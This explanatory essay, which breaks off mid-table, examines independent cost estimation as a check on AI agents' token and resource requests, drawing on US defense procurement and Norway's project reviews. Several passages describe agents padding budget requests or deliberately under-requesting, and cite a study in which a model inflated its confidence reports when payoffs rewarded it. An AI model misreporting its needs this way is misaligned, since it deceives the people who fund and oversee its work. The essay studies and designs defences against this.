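# Independent cost estimation as a check on AI agents' resource requests

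## What an independent estimate is meant to check

An independent cost estimate is a prediction of what a task should cost, made by a person, office or program that the requester does not control. Governments have long used such estimates for weapons and public works, where whoever asks for the funds knows the project far better than the officials who approve it. AI agents create the same problem with smaller and much more frequent requests, because the agent has usually seen more of the job than the person or program that must answer.

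An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that use tools such as memory, a web browser and control of a computer to pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language. Software around the model, called a harness, connects it to these tools and returns the results. For example, a coding agent given a bug report opens files, runs tests, edits the program and reruns the tests, repeating these steps until it fixes the bug or stops trying.

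Providers bill this work in tokens, each a short word or part of one. At every round the harness sends the model the whole history of the job, so a file that the agent opened in round three is billed again in every later round. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from 2025 on 500 real software bugs and found that the agents used roughly a thousand times as many tokens as ordinary chat about code. Most were input tokens, which the model reads and which cost less than the output tokens it writes. According to TechRadar's *Tokenmaxxing*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in August 2026.

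Agents can use, and request, resources other than tokens. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates an internal budget, which the model's own computation uses up, from an external one, which its actions commit. An agent that orders stock for a warehouse may use few tokens while committing money, weeks of delivery time and shelf space. An agent that runs simulations ties up processors that other people are waiting for.

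Some companies have become concerned about how much they spend on AI. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, reports that an employee at one business was spending over $150,000 a month on tokens, and that Uber capped each employee at $1,500 a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, describes a smaller loss. A flat monthly cap prevents the largest overspending, but it treats trivial and hard jobs alike. Distinguishing between them requires an estimate of what each job should cost.

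### Who knows what

The grantor of a request may have only a two-sentence description of a bug, while the agent can open the program's files. Bai and colleagues write that the agent doing the work has "privileged access to the information that drives cost": the files it would explore, the tools it would call, and how much planning it would do. The grantor's sense of how hard the job looks is a poor substitute for that information. Human experts had rated the 500 bugs by how long a professional would need to fix them, and the ratings correlated only loosely with token use. Nearly 7 percent of the bugs rated at under fifteen minutes took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour.

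Accounting researchers have studied the same imbalance between people. In the experiment reported in *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting* (Church, Hannan and Kuang, 2012), a participant playing a division manager learns the exact cost of production and then asks headquarters for funds. Headquarters knows only the distribution of possible costs, pays any request within the possible range, and never learns the true cost. The division keeps any money it receives above that cost.

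An AI agent's position differs from that manager's in two ways. It cannot predict its own cost exactly, since two runs of the same task can differ widely. The harness also records usage, so the grantor can check afterwards what the job consumed. The grantor's position differs too. The experimenters gave headquarters the distribution of costs, while someone who approves agents' requests needs an estimator to build one.

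### Three figures and two meanings of "need"

An agent's request can be checked against an independent estimate, which is someone else's prediction of the cost, and against the actual cost, which is measured when the job ends. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, wants two comparisons among figures like these. In GAO's *The Four Characteristics of a Reliable Cost Estimate*, a credible estimate has been compared with one from a group outside the organization doing the buying, and an accurate estimate comes with a record and explanation of any gap between estimated and actual costs. The first comparison tests the request and can be made before any money is spent, while the second has to wait until the job ends and tests the estimator as well.

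The actual cost is the figure most likely to be mistaken for what the task needed. An agent that receives 3 million tokens and uses 2.9 million may have needed only 1 million and wasted the rest. In the costliest runs that Bai and colleagues examined, agents went back to view and edit the same files far more often, and accuracy had already levelled off. If the grantor instead stops the run at 1 million, the record will show 1 million, but not how many tokens the agent would have needed to finish. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* that the cost records of capped runs cannot separate failures that cost little from failures caused by the cap.

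"Need" is also ambiguous. It can mean what this particular agent would use, given its model and habits, or what a competent agent would have to use. The difference is large. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same bugs, and the models that used more tokens overall also used more on the 230 bugs that all eight models solved. A request could therefore match what Kimi-K2 would use and still exceed what the bug requires by more than a million tokens.

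Defense buyers distinguish "will-cost" estimates from "should-cost" estimates. According to MITRE's *Should-Cost Management*, a guide from a nonprofit that does research for the US government, a will-cost estimate extrapolates from history, aims at a confidence level between 50 and 80 percent, and sets the program's budget. A should-cost estimate subtracts a list of specific savings from the will-cost figure to give the program's managers a target to beat. Under *15.407-4 Should-cost review* (2026) in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's purchasing rulebook, a team examines a contractor's workforce, methods, equipment and management for waste instead of assuming that the contractor's past costs were efficient.

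Which meaning an estimator captures depends largely on its data. One that learns from an agent's own past runs produces a will-cost figure that includes the agent's waste. If the agent habitually reads every file twice, the estimate allows for that. This figure is right for judging whether the agent will run out of budget, but wrong for judging whether the job should go to a different agent. Padding means asking for more than the agent would use, so it should be judged against the will-cost figure. Inefficiency is a separate problem, which cutting the request does not fix.

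### Padding and buying in

A request can mislead by being too high or too low. Padding means asking for more than the task needs. Accountants call the excess budgetary slack, and in the organizations Church and colleagues consider, the manager's unit consumes it as perks or leisure. Buying in means asking for too little to get started, then returning for more. The term comes from government contracting, where FAR's *3.501-1 Definition* (2026) applies it to a bidder who offers a price below its anticipated costs, expecting to raise the price after the award or to recover the loss on overpriced follow-on contracts. An agent could do the same by requesting 500,000 tokens for a repair that it expects to take 2 million. When the tokens run out, the repair is unfinished, and if the grantor refuses more, the first 500,000 are wasted.

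An agent can make either error honestly. It may ask for too much because it has allowed for every test failing twice, or too little because it has allowed for no failures. A reviewer can't tell from the number alone whether the error was honest. At present, honest errors tend to be underestimates. All eight models that Bai and colleagues tested underestimated their own token use. Lin and colleagues tested five models on four kinds of task, and in all twenty combinations the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it.

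Strategy may well push the other way, and older fields are an uncertain guide here. Sponsors of weapons programs and public works mostly underestimate costs, because a cheap project wins approval more easily and few governments abandon one that is half-built. MITRE quotes a complaint about the cost and schedule overruns that "have plagued defense programs for years". When an agent asks for a token budget, somebody has often already decided that the job is worth doing. The agent's risk is then running out of tokens, which may give it a reason to ask for more than it needs.

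An agent with too small a budget can fail at tasks it could otherwise complete. Nabi and colleagues gave small open models short faulty programs to repair. The main model fixed 73.5 percent of them without a binding limit, but 53.5 percent under an enforced cap that allowed about two attempts. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports a larger effect for an agent building simulation models of electrical circuits. With a budget of 115,000 output tokens, the agent succeeded in 1 of 48 runs, usually because it used up the budget before writing anything. With 230,000, it succeeded in 32 of 62.

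The cap helped whoever was paying in the repair tasks but hurt them in the simulation tasks. In the repair tasks, it cut the tokens spent per solved task about twelvefold, because it mostly stopped long runs that were making no progress. In the simulation tasks, doubling the smaller budget cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of eight or more. For the agent, a bigger grant can only help if its score depends on finished tasks and there is no penalty for unused tokens.

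The nearest evidence on whether language models act on such an incentive concerns confidence rather than cost. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) fixed a model's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the same model to report its confidence again under different payoff rules. When the reports determined which answers the system selected, the model inflated them. A scoring rule that rewards accurate reports reduced the inflation but didn't eliminate it. A model that overstates its confidence to get its answer selected might also overstate its costs to get a budget, but the experiment doesn't prove this. Church and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which human managers often padded their budgets less than they could have. In their own experiment, managers padded more when an assistant shared the proceeds.

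Optimism lowers an agent's request while its incentives may raise it, and each bias can mask the other. An estimator modeled on those in defense or infrastructure would look for requests that are too low. It might also adopt the usual correction in those fields, which is to add a percentage to the requester's figure because past figures proved too low. If an agent had padded its request to 3 million tokens, adding 40 percent would lead the grantor to approve 4.2 million.

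### An example: 3 million tokens for one bug

Suppose an agent asks for 3 million tokens to fix a software bug. At the Fable 5 prices above, that would cost $30 if every token were input and $150 if every token were output. The actual bill would probably be near or below $30, since agents mostly read and providers discount text the model has already processed. No company would pay an analyst to review a request that small, but a company that receives thousands of them a day might well want a program to do it, provided the program costs much less to run than it saves.

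The independent estimator, here a program, returns a P50 of 1 million tokens, a P80 of 2 million and a P95 of 4 million. These percentiles mean that, of 100 comparable bugs, 50 should stay within 1 million tokens, 80 within 2 million and 95 within 4 million. The remaining 5 should use more than 4 million, and the estimate sets no upper limit for them. The limit rises by 1 million tokens between the 50th and 80th bugs and by 2 million between the 80th and 95th, although the second range covers half as many bugs. This widening is typical of agents' token use.

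The request falls between P80 and P95, at roughly P90 if requirements rise smoothly between the two. About one comparable bug in ten would therefore need more than the agent is asking for. The chance that the request is padded also depends on how often agents pad and on what this agent has seen in the repository, so P90 does not imply a nine-in-ten chance of padding. An agent working on one of the harder bugs should be asking for 3 million or more.

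All of this assumes that the percentiles are accurate, which a single job cannot show. If the repair uses 5 million tokens, the estimator may have been wrong, or this may be one of the 5 bugs in 100 that it allowed for. Checking the percentiles requires measuring coverage over many jobs, meaning the share whose actual usage falls within the stated range. Suppose the estimator has made forecasts for 200 jobs, all now complete. If 160 stayed within their P80, coverage is 80 percent and the label is right. If only 120 did, the stated P80 is really a P60, and a grantor who relies on it will challenge sound requests. If 190 did, it is really a P95, and the grantor will approve padded requests.

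An estimator can almost always capture the actual cost by giving a very wide range, such as zero to a billion tokens. Lin and colleagues penalize wide ranges when they score models' forecasts of their own remaining cost. A range that misses the actual cost scores 0. A range that contains it scores 1 minus the ratio of its width to the actual cost, with a minimum of 0. For an actual cost of 2 million tokens, a range of 1.5 to 2.5 million scores 0.5. A range of 1 to 4 million also contains the actual cost, but it scores 0 because its width, 3 million, exceeds that cost.

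The check has four parts in a fixed order. The inputs are the bug report, the repository and records of the resources earlier repairs used. A prediction method turns these into a figure, and the stated uncertainty expands that figure into a P50, a P80 and a P95. The grantor can then approve the 3 million, approve 2 million and let the agent ask for more later, ask the agent to explain its request, or refuse. Mistakes carry forward from one part to the next and are hard to catch later. If the agent could write the repair records itself, even a careful grantor would be relying on the agent's own numbers.

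## How independent cost estimates are made in defense procurement

The US Defense Department has made independent cost estimates of its largest purchases for more than fifty years. When the Army, Navy or Air Force wants a new weapon, the service estimates what it will cost, and an office outside that service makes its own estimate before senior officials approve the program.

The outside office began in 1972 as the Cost Analysis Improvement Group (CAIG), part of the staff of the Secretary of Defense. At first it mainly reviewed the services' estimates, according to *The Accuracy of Independent Estimates of the Procurement Costs of Major Systems* (McNicol, Tyson and colleagues, 2005), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the department. The group replaced the parts of a service's estimate that it disputed and kept the rest. Cost offices within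 the Army, Navy and Air Force shared the work. In 1983 Congress required officials to consider an independent estimate before a major program entered full development, and again before production. About ten years later the group gained many more staff and took sole responsibility for the required estimates.

A 2009 law moved the group's people and duties into a new Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), which also helps draw up the department's budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2024), CAPE had 157 staff and a budget of $67.9 million in fiscal 2023. That year the House voted to abolish the office and repeal the requirement for independent estimates, after some members complained that CAPE was not open enough with Congress. The final act kept both the office and the requirement.

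### The legal meaning of "independent"

For decades the law defined independence by who could give the estimator orders. The U.S. Code's *Independent cost estimates; operational manpower requirements* required the estimate for a program decided at the Secretary's level to come from an office "not under the supervision, direction, or control" of the department or agency buying the weapon. Even a Navy analyst with no personal stake in a new ship could not supply its independent estimate, because the analyst's superiors were buying the ship. An outside office could still use the Navy's data or arrive at the Navy's figure. McNicol and colleagues treat independence as Congress's means of showing decision makers a realistic cost.

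The present rule, the U.S. Code's *Independent cost estimate required before approval*, instead names an official, the director of CAPE, who must have "conducted or approved" the estimate. A service's own cost office can therefore do the work if the director approves the result, so the estimate's independence depends heavily on the director's position. The President appoints the director, subject to Senate confirmation. The U.S. Code's *Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* also lets the director speak to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. Other sections give the director timely access to any department records the work requires, including classified and proprietary ones, and a right to join the discussion when the two estimates disagree.

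The director of CAPE does not make the final decision. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Michael Payne*, from late 2025, Payne, then the acting director and a nominee for the permanent post, described CAPE as "an advising organization, not a policy- or decision-making organization". In the fiscal 2024 act, Congress ordered the Secretary to create a team to challenge CAPE's own methods, assumptions and data. Payne agreed that this team should not report to CAPE's director. The estimators would then also be checked by people who do not report to them. As of September 2025, Congress had received no notice that the team existed.

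### The requirement in 2026

The independent estimate must cover the cost of development, production, construction, operation and personnel over a program's whole life, whichever budget pays. A service therefore can't make a ship look cheap by leaving out crew costs that another budget covers. The U.S. Code requires an estimate before full development and before production. It also requires one when cost growth forces the department to recertify a program, and before the department signs a military construction contract worth more than $500 million. An estimate was also required at an earlier milestone until December 2024, when an act of Congress removed that requirement. The same act replaced several conditions for entering full development with a list of factors to weigh, a change that the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes as aimed at "streamlining" approval.

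The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 changed much of how the department buys weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's *The FY26 NDAA* lists a faster process for setting requirements and a single executive in charge of each portfolio of programs. But in the section creating the CAPE director's post, the act only updated a cross-reference and required the director to follow objectives set elsewhere in the same body of law. The chapter on independent estimates was still in force in August 2026, and its rule on risk, the U.S. Code's *Discussion of Risk in Cost Estimates*, had not changed since 2024.

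Any further change would probably come through the next annual act, as the attempted repeal did. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists the bills as H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate. House Republicans (2026) announced in July that the House had passed its version.

### From a description to a cost

GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020) divides cost estimation into twelve steps, from defining the estimate's purpose to updating it with actual costs. The example of a hypothetical aircraft shows how the central steps fit together.

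Estimators start from a technical description, which sets out what the system is for, how it must perform and how its parts fit together. For an aircraft, it would include the weight, speed and engine. The estimators then divide the program into a list of elements called a work breakdown structure. The list for this example aircraft has only an airframe, an engine and final assembly, but a real one has several levels and includes testing, training and spare parts. The list helps estimators avoid leaving work out or counting it twice, and lets them price each element by whichever method suits it. GAO compares three methods: analogy, engineering build-up and parametric estimating.

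An estimate by analogy starts with the cost of one finished item and adjusts it for the ways the new item differs. If the service's last engine cost $10 million and engineers judge that the new, more powerful one will cost 20 percent more, the estimate is $12 million. This method needs very little data, but the 20 percent is a judgment, and the old engine may have been unusually cheap or expensive.

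An engineering build-up totals the cost of the labor and materials in a detailed plan. If final assembly takes 60,000 hours at $150 an hour and uses $6 million of materials, it costs $15 million. The method works best once production is under way and the hours are known. Before that, it tends to leave out work that nobody has thought of.

A parametric estimate uses a formula, fitted to past items, that relates cost to something measurable. Here the estimators have the costs of four past airframes, converted to the same year's prices, and the formula cost = 4 × weight^0.8 fits them fairly well.

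| Past airframe | Weight (tonnes) | Actual cost ($ million) | Cost from formula ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 15 | 14.5 |
| B | 10 | 22 | 25.2 |
| C | 20 | 51 | 43.9 |
| D | 40 | 73 | 76.5 |

Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the weight raises the cost by about 74 percent instead of 100. The new airframe should weigh 30 tonnes, which gives a cost of about $61 million. The past costs ranged from 13 percent below the formula's estimates to 16 percent above them, so a rough range for the new airframe is $53 million to $71 million. Four airframes are too few to say with much confidence how often a new one's cost would fall outside that range.

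The formula also needs a characteristic that estimators can know in advance. Engineers can set a target weight for an airframe, but software is often measured in lines of code, and nobody knows that number until the code is written. Payne named software among the areas where CAPE's estimates need to improve.

Whatever the method, the law requires estimators to base their figures, as far as practicable, on historical actual costs and on what contractors and the government have demonstrated they can do, rather than on promises.

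The three elements add up to $88 million per aircraft. Each cost is uncertain, so the estimators give it a probability distribution. A computer draws one cost from each distribution, adds the three together and repeats this thousands of times. Sorting the totals gives the P50, the P80 and the other percentiles.

The P80 depends heavily on whether the errors are related. Suppose they follow bell curves with standard deviations of $9 million for the airframe and $3 million for each of the others. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the P80 is about $96 million. If all three rise and fall together, it is about $101 million. A heavier aircraft needs a more powerful engine and more assembly work, so an estimator who treats the errors as unrelated will probably set the P80 too low.

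Estimators also check their own work before presenting it. They can price the largest element again by another method, or change one input at a time to see which affects the estimate most. If an analogy with airframe C put the new airframe at $90 million, estimators would need to explain the gap from $61 million before anyone relied on either figure.

The independent estimators then reconcile their estimate with that of the sponsor, here the service that wants the aircraft. Suppose the service has estimated $78 million. The two estimates agree on the engine and assembly, but the service has put the airframe at $51 million because it expects a new manufacturing method to save labor. The dispute is now over whether that method will save $10 million an aircraft, which is much easier to investigate than whether $78 million "seems low".

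Disputes over cost estimates often concern assumptions that look minor. McNicol and colleagues mention the provision for initial spare parts and the slope of the learning curve, which describes how labor per unit falls as workers gain experience. On a 90 percent curve, each doubling of output cuts the labor for the latest unit by 10 percent, so the hundredth aircraft takes about half the labor of the first. On an 85 percent curve, it takes about a third. A five-point difference in slope can therefore greatly change the labor cost of a long production run.

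### The 10 percent rule

The law requires officials to consider the independent estimate, but not to adopt it. McNicol and colleagues describe the "largely unwritten" rules that the department's review board followed for programs entering development between 1985 and 1998. The service's figure was the default. Cost came up only if someone with the standing to raise it did so, and the rule of thumb was to raise it when the independent figure for a major part of the program's life-cycle cost was more than 10 percent higher than the service's. CAIG then had to show which elements of the service's estimate were unrealistic. A deciding official who accepted its argument usually corrected only those elements.

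In the aircraft example, the independent P50 of $88 million is 13 percent above the service's request of $78 million, so the board would discuss the airframe. If the service had asked for $81 million, the gap would have been under 9 percent. Cost would probably not have come up, and the program would have gone ahead at $81 million even though the independent P50 was $7 million higher.

In 8 of the 25 programs in the IDA sample, the independent estimate of procurement cost was more than 10 percent above the service's. Officials based procurement funding wholly on the independent estimate in only one of them. In four programs the independent estimate was slightly lower than the service's, and nobody raised cost as an issue. The rules were designed to catch buying in, which means underestimating cost to win approval, so they did not flag padded estimates. A grantor who copied them for AI agents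 would approve a request for three times what the job needed.

Critics of the independent estimates also argued for keeping the service's lower figure, since a budget is a way to control a contractor as well as a forecast. They called those estimates self-fulfilling prophecies, because a program given more money will find ways to spend it. Defenders replied that a realistic estimate is still tight, because the manager and contractor must work hard to contain costs to meet it. McNicol and colleagues suggest looking afterwards for signs of excess funding, such as new features added without new money, or money removed without any loss of features.

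Agreement between the two estimates became harder to interpret after 1992, as CAIG began taking the initiative earlier in the process. Some of its most useful work went into changing the service's figure before the review board saw it. This probably improved the requests, but it also meant that two close figures might reflect weeks of negotiation instead of two separate analyses with the same result.

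### Pricing a design that others have written

Independent estimators price a program that other people have specified, which is the main limit of the practice. In the Defense Department, the office running the program writes the technical description. McNicol and colleagues note that the program's planners have settled many of the large features that determine its cost by the time of the main review.

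Suppose the aircraft's weight grows from the planned 30 tonnes to 36 during development. The same formula now gives $70 million for the airframe and $97 million for the whole aircraft, even if the engine and assembly cost no more than expected. If the service had asked for $85 million, the independent estimate of $88 million would have been within 4 percent of the request, and the board would have taken the two figures as confirming each other. The program would still have overrun its budget by $12 million per aircraft. Comparing two estimates can expose different assumptions about cost, but not an error in a specification that both used.

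Estimators can partly work around this by treating the weight as uncertain and looking up how much weight past aircraft gained during development. The law also requires their estimate to identify alternatives that could reduce cost and risk. CAPE has more influence earlier, when it guides the analysis of alternatives, a comparison of different ways to meet the same military need. Once the department has chosen a design, CAPE can criticize the design's assumptions but cannot change them.

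Changing specifications also make it harder to judge whether an estimate was right. Before comparing estimates with actual costs, McNicol and colleagues adjusted the costs for changes in the number of weapons bought and for features that the service chose to add later. This is fair to the estimators, who priced the program as it stood, but the buyer still has to pay for the added features.

### What carries over to software agents

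The separate reporting line is easy to reproduce for AI agents. The estimator can run under an account that the requesting agent cannot change, and the people who maintain the estimator can answer to whoever pays, not to the team whose agent is asking. The estimator can also have its own data, because the harness records what each job consumed. CAPE relies on a legal right of access to get comparable records, and contractors have separate legal duties to disclose true cost data. The statute's rule about covering all costs is also worth copying, because an agent's request may count only its tokens and leave out the test machines it will occupy for six hours.

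It is just as important for the reviewing office to have its own method. CAIG at first started from the service's figure, so that figure stood wherever the reviewers had no objection. A program that has to judge whether an agent's request for 3 million tokens is reasonable is in the same position. It would be safer for the program to produce its own figure before it sees the request.

Written reconciliation also applies to AI agents' requests, and software could do most of it. Suppose the agent divides its 3 million tokens into 1 million for reading code, 0.5 million for editing and 1.5 million for running tests. Similar repairs have typically used 1 million tokens, made up of 0.5 million for reading, 0.2 million for editing and 0.3 million for tests. Tests account for 1.2 million of the 2 million difference, so the grantor can ask about them. The agent might answer that this project's test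 suite prints very long logs, which another program can check in seconds.

Specifications may cause less trouble for AI agents' requests than they do in defense. A user usually writes the bug report, so an estimator that works from the report does not depend on the agent's assumptions. The estimator loses this independence if it works from the agent's plan instead, because a budget for rewriting a whole module will look reasonable even when the bug needs a one-line fix. It also loses it when the agent divides a large job into smaller ones and requests a budget for each, because the agent is then writing the specifications too.

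The 10 percent threshold does not suit AI agents' resource requests. In the software repair described earlier, the P80 was twice the P50, so a 10 percent gap between the request and the estimate would mean almost nothing.

The Defense Department can also spend far more on each estimate than a company checking AI agents' requests could, because its requests are few and huge. An independent estimate of a major weapon takes a team of analysts months. CAPE's whole budget in fiscal 2023 was about 0.04 percent of the $170 billion the department requested for procurement the following year. A 2018 RAND study found that the office had too few staff and too little data to do all the cost work the law required, although Payne considered its staffing sufficient in 2025. The same share of a $30 software repair is just over one cent, which would buy about 1,200 input tokens at the Fable 5 price. A company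 could reasonably spend more than that on checking, but it could not have a leading model read the entire repository for every request, so most estimates would have to come from a formula or a small model.

An estimator for coding agents could have hundreds of finished jobs to learn from by the end of its first day, while a weapon's actual costs take years to become known. When the department approves a weapon for full development, most of the production spending is still several years away and will continue for ten years or more. McNicol and colleagues believed they were the first to directly test the independent estimates' accuracy, more than thirty years after the practice began, and they could find the necessary records for only 25 of the 63 programs they started with.

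## How accurate outside estimates of public projects have been

McNicol and colleagues examined how often the independent estimates by the Pentagon's Cost Analysis Improvement Group (CAIG) failed to flag a request that proved far too low, and how often they raised a false alarm about a sound one. The results rest on the 25 of 63 programs that had usable records, and these programs may not be typical. Among the other 38 programs, 15 had no surviving CAIG report, 18 had only one of the two estimates needed for the comparison, and five had other problems. Before fiscal 1994, some CAIG reports gave only a verbal judgment of risk, which can't be scored for accuracy.

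McNicol and colleagues counted an estimate as acceptable if the actual cost of buying the weapons came within 25 percent of it. The upper limit comes from a 1982 law that requires the department to certify to Congress that a program is essential to national security when a weapon's unit cost grows by more than 25 percent. They admit that the lower limit is arbitrary. They left out development costs, and for unfinished programs the "actual" cost includes money budgeted for later years.

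| | Service's request proved too low | Service's request did not prove too low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent estimate more than 10% higher | 6 (hits) | 2 (false alarms) | 8 |
| Independent estimate no more than 10% higher | 2 (misses) | 15 (passed) | 17 |
| Total | 8 | 17 | 25 |

The check gave warnings on 6 of the 8 requests that were too low (75 percent) and on 2 of the 17 that were not (12 percent). McNicol and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 25 percent because they divide the 2 false alarms by all 8 warnings. Their figure measures how often a warning is wrong, while the 12 percent measures how often the check delays a sound request.

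Only the 12 percent rate at which sound estimates were wrongly challenged has much chance of holding in other settings, because the share of warnings that are false depends on how many requests are too low. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests from AI agents are too low, and an estimator performs exactly as well as CAIG did. It catches 15 of the 20 and wrongly challenges about 115 of the other 980, so nearly nine in ten of its warnings are false.

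The rates are also imprecise because there are so few programs. Six hits out of eight is statistically compatible with a true hit rate from about 35 to 97 percent.

### How much of the score is judgment

On cost alone, only 10 of the 17 programs where the two estimates roughly agreed came within 25 percent of the service's figure. Six overran it by more than 25 percent, and one underran it by more than 25 percent. McNicol and colleagues still scored the estimates for four of the six overruns as acceptable, because an earlier IDA study suggested that something other than a poor estimate was a major cause. This raised the number of acceptable estimates to 14. They call these attributions the largest uncertainty in their results.

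McNicol and colleagues also relied on judgment for four of the six programs where they counted the independent estimate as right, because nobody could calculate the relevant cost growth. Two of these programs used unprecedented contracting strategies, one ended during development, and one had to be restructured before it won approval. They counted all four as right because the independent estimators had identified a major reason why the service's estimate would fail.

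| How the programs are scored | Requests that proved too low | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As McNicol and colleagues scored them | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Counting every overrun above 25%, whatever its cause | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Using only the 21 programs with calculable cost growth | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The last row is too harsh on the estimators because it leaves out four warnings that were probably right. The first row is the fairest to them, since they cannot foresee a badly run contract. But the middle row, which shows half the bad requests caught, is the most useful to whoever pays for overruns, because they pay whatever the cause.

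Agreement between the two estimates was also weaker evidence than the department's review board assumed. Of the 138 weapons programs in the department's cost database, 91 (66 percent) stayed within 25 percent of their approved baseline. Of the 17 programs where the estimates agreed, 10 (59 percent) did. The samples differ and 17 is a small number, but there is no sign here that programs were more likely to stay within that range when the estimates agreed.

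The 17 cases are also weak evidence of how accurate the independent estimates were. McNicol and colleagues gave each one the same score as the service's figure, because the board treated close estimates as confirming each other. Suppose a service asks for $100 million, the independent estimate is $109 million, and the weapon costs $130 million. Under the study's rule, the service's figure is too low. The independent estimate is scored as too low as well, although the cost exceeded it by only 19 percent, which is within the rule's limit.

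When the independent estimate was well above the service's, it was more useful as a warning than as a forecast. In the four such programs with calculable cost growth, McNicol and colleagues judged it too high in two and too low in the other two. The one program that officials funded wholly on the independent estimate still overran by 20 to 25 percent, although that estimate was nearly double the service's. This is some evidence, from a single case, against the claim that programs simply spend whatever a generous estimate allows.

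The check did not catch padding. Two services' requests proved more than 25 percent too high. The independent estimate agreed with one request and was higher than the other, which triggered a warning that the second request was too low. An estimator for AI agents would need to be tested separately on padded requests.

### Cost growth before and after 1972

Earlier studies mostly compared cost growth before and after the department began independent costing in 1972. McNicol and colleagues reproduce such figures, adjusted for inflation and the number of weapons bought, and partly for later design changes.

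| Fiscal years | Programs | Average growth in procurement cost | Programs that grew by 30% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–73 | 15 | 30% | 40% |
| 1974–83 | 40 | 16% | 20% |
| 1984–92 | 57 | 16% | 19% |
| 1993–97 | 26 | 18% | 38% |

Average cost growth fell by almost half after 1972. It stayed about the same in the later periods, which begin roughly when the department strengthened the process, by law in 1983 and with more staff in 1992. In the last period, the share of programs with large overruns returned almost to its old level. McNicol and colleagues note that the department was then preoccupied with reforming how it bought weapons, and that it enforced realistic costing less strictly. That may explain why a stronger CAIG did not produce better results.

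The drop after 1972 has at least two possible explanations. The independent estimates may have been more accurate than the services' and corrected them. Or the services may have made more careful or simply higher estimates because they knew somebody would check them, in which case even a mediocre independent estimator would have had much the same effect. The averages are consistent with both explanations. Other things also changed in those years, and the baseline is only 15 programs.

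Lower cost growth also does not mean that weapons became cheaper. If a program costs $130 million and the service asks for $100 million, growth is 30 percent. If the prospect of a review leads the service to ask for $112 million, growth falls to 16 percent, but the program still costs $130 million. A more accurate budget is useful, but it saves the buyer money only if the higher figure changes a decision.

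### Norway's compulsory review

Since 2000, Norway has required an outside review of the costs of most large state projects. The country had a series of scandals over public works in the 1980s and 1990s, and a government working group found that 8 of 11 large projects had gone over budget.

According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The State project model* (2025), Norway's rule requiring outside review now covers projects above 1 billion kroner (roughly $100 million), or 300 million kroner for digital ones. Oil investments and several state companies are exempt. Consultants review the cost estimate before parliament votes on the money. Since 2005, they have also done a separate review of the choice of concept, such as whether to build a bridge or a tunnel.

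For the cost review, the agency that wants the project submits its plan, a complete cost estimate and at least two possible contract strategies. The reviewers come from one of seven groups of firms under contract to the finance ministry. According to *The quality assurance scheme*, a description by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, they make their own analysis of the uncertainty in the total cost and recommend a budget, usually within two to five months. They are less independent than CAPE's analysts because they start from the agency's own estimate and because the ministry responsible for the project commissions the review jointly with the finance ministry.

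The estimates include a P50 and a P85, and different people control the money up to each. Say a road has a P50 of 2 billion kroner and a P85 of 2.4 billion, and the agency has listed 100 million kroner of features that it could drop if costs rose. Parliament would normally approve 2.3 billion, which is the P85 minus that list. The agency would have to aim for 2 billion and would need its ministry's consent to use the other 300 million, which is a reserve. *Kvalitetssikret etter alle statens regler* (Bakke, Knudssøn and Larsen, 2014), a report by journalists at the public broadcaster NRK, recounts that most of the ministries in the original working group opposed this reserve because they feared that agencies would spend it.

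Most reviewed projects have stayed within the approved budget. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) examined 96 of them and found that about a quarter went over. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) examined 111 projects and found that they finished on average 5 percent below budget but ten months late. Only about a third met both their cost and schedule targets.

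The results look different against the P50. *State of Norwegian Projects 2025* (2025), from Concept, the research program that studies the scheme, found that 94 projects cost on average 4.4 percent more than that target, and that 41 percent came in below it. If the P50s were right, about 50 percent should have, though with 94 projects the gap could just about be chance. The approved budget is set slightly below the P85, so if the P85s were right, somewhat more than 15 percent of projects should have exceeded it. About 25 percent did. The estimates therefore seem slightly optimistic.

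These counts measure overruns against the budget that parliament approved late in planning, so they exclude any cost increase between the first sketch and the vote. They also leave out projects still under construction, and troubled projects take longer to finish. According to the 2024 study, several large projects now being built have problems with both cost and schedule.

Much of the research on the scheme comes from people with a connection to it. Bakke and colleagues found that the finance ministry, which runs the reviews, had given the Concept program 85 million kroner over 13 years. They also found that some researchers at the program's university had written reviews themselves, even after the ministry hired the university to study the reviews. These ties are a reason to be careful with the interpretation of the numbers, but they don't make the numbers wrong, since final costs and approved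 budgets are fairly hard facts.

The reviews also create extra work and delay that do not appear in any overrun figure. Norway's road agency told its ministry in 2012 that it was making up alternative routes because the rules for comparing concepts required several. According to Bakke and colleagues, new rescue helicopters were ready to be ordered in 2003 when the finance ministry insisted on another study to meet the new requirements. That study reached much the same conclusion as the earlier ones.

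### Fewer overruns without better accuracy

*The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) makes the most detailed comparison, between 18 road projects estimated before the reviews began and 22 estimated afterwards. All had estimated costs above 500 million kroner, the threshold for review at the time.

| | Before review (18 projects) | After review (22 projects) |
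|---|---|---|
| Average difference between actual cost and estimate | +13.0% | −10.8% |
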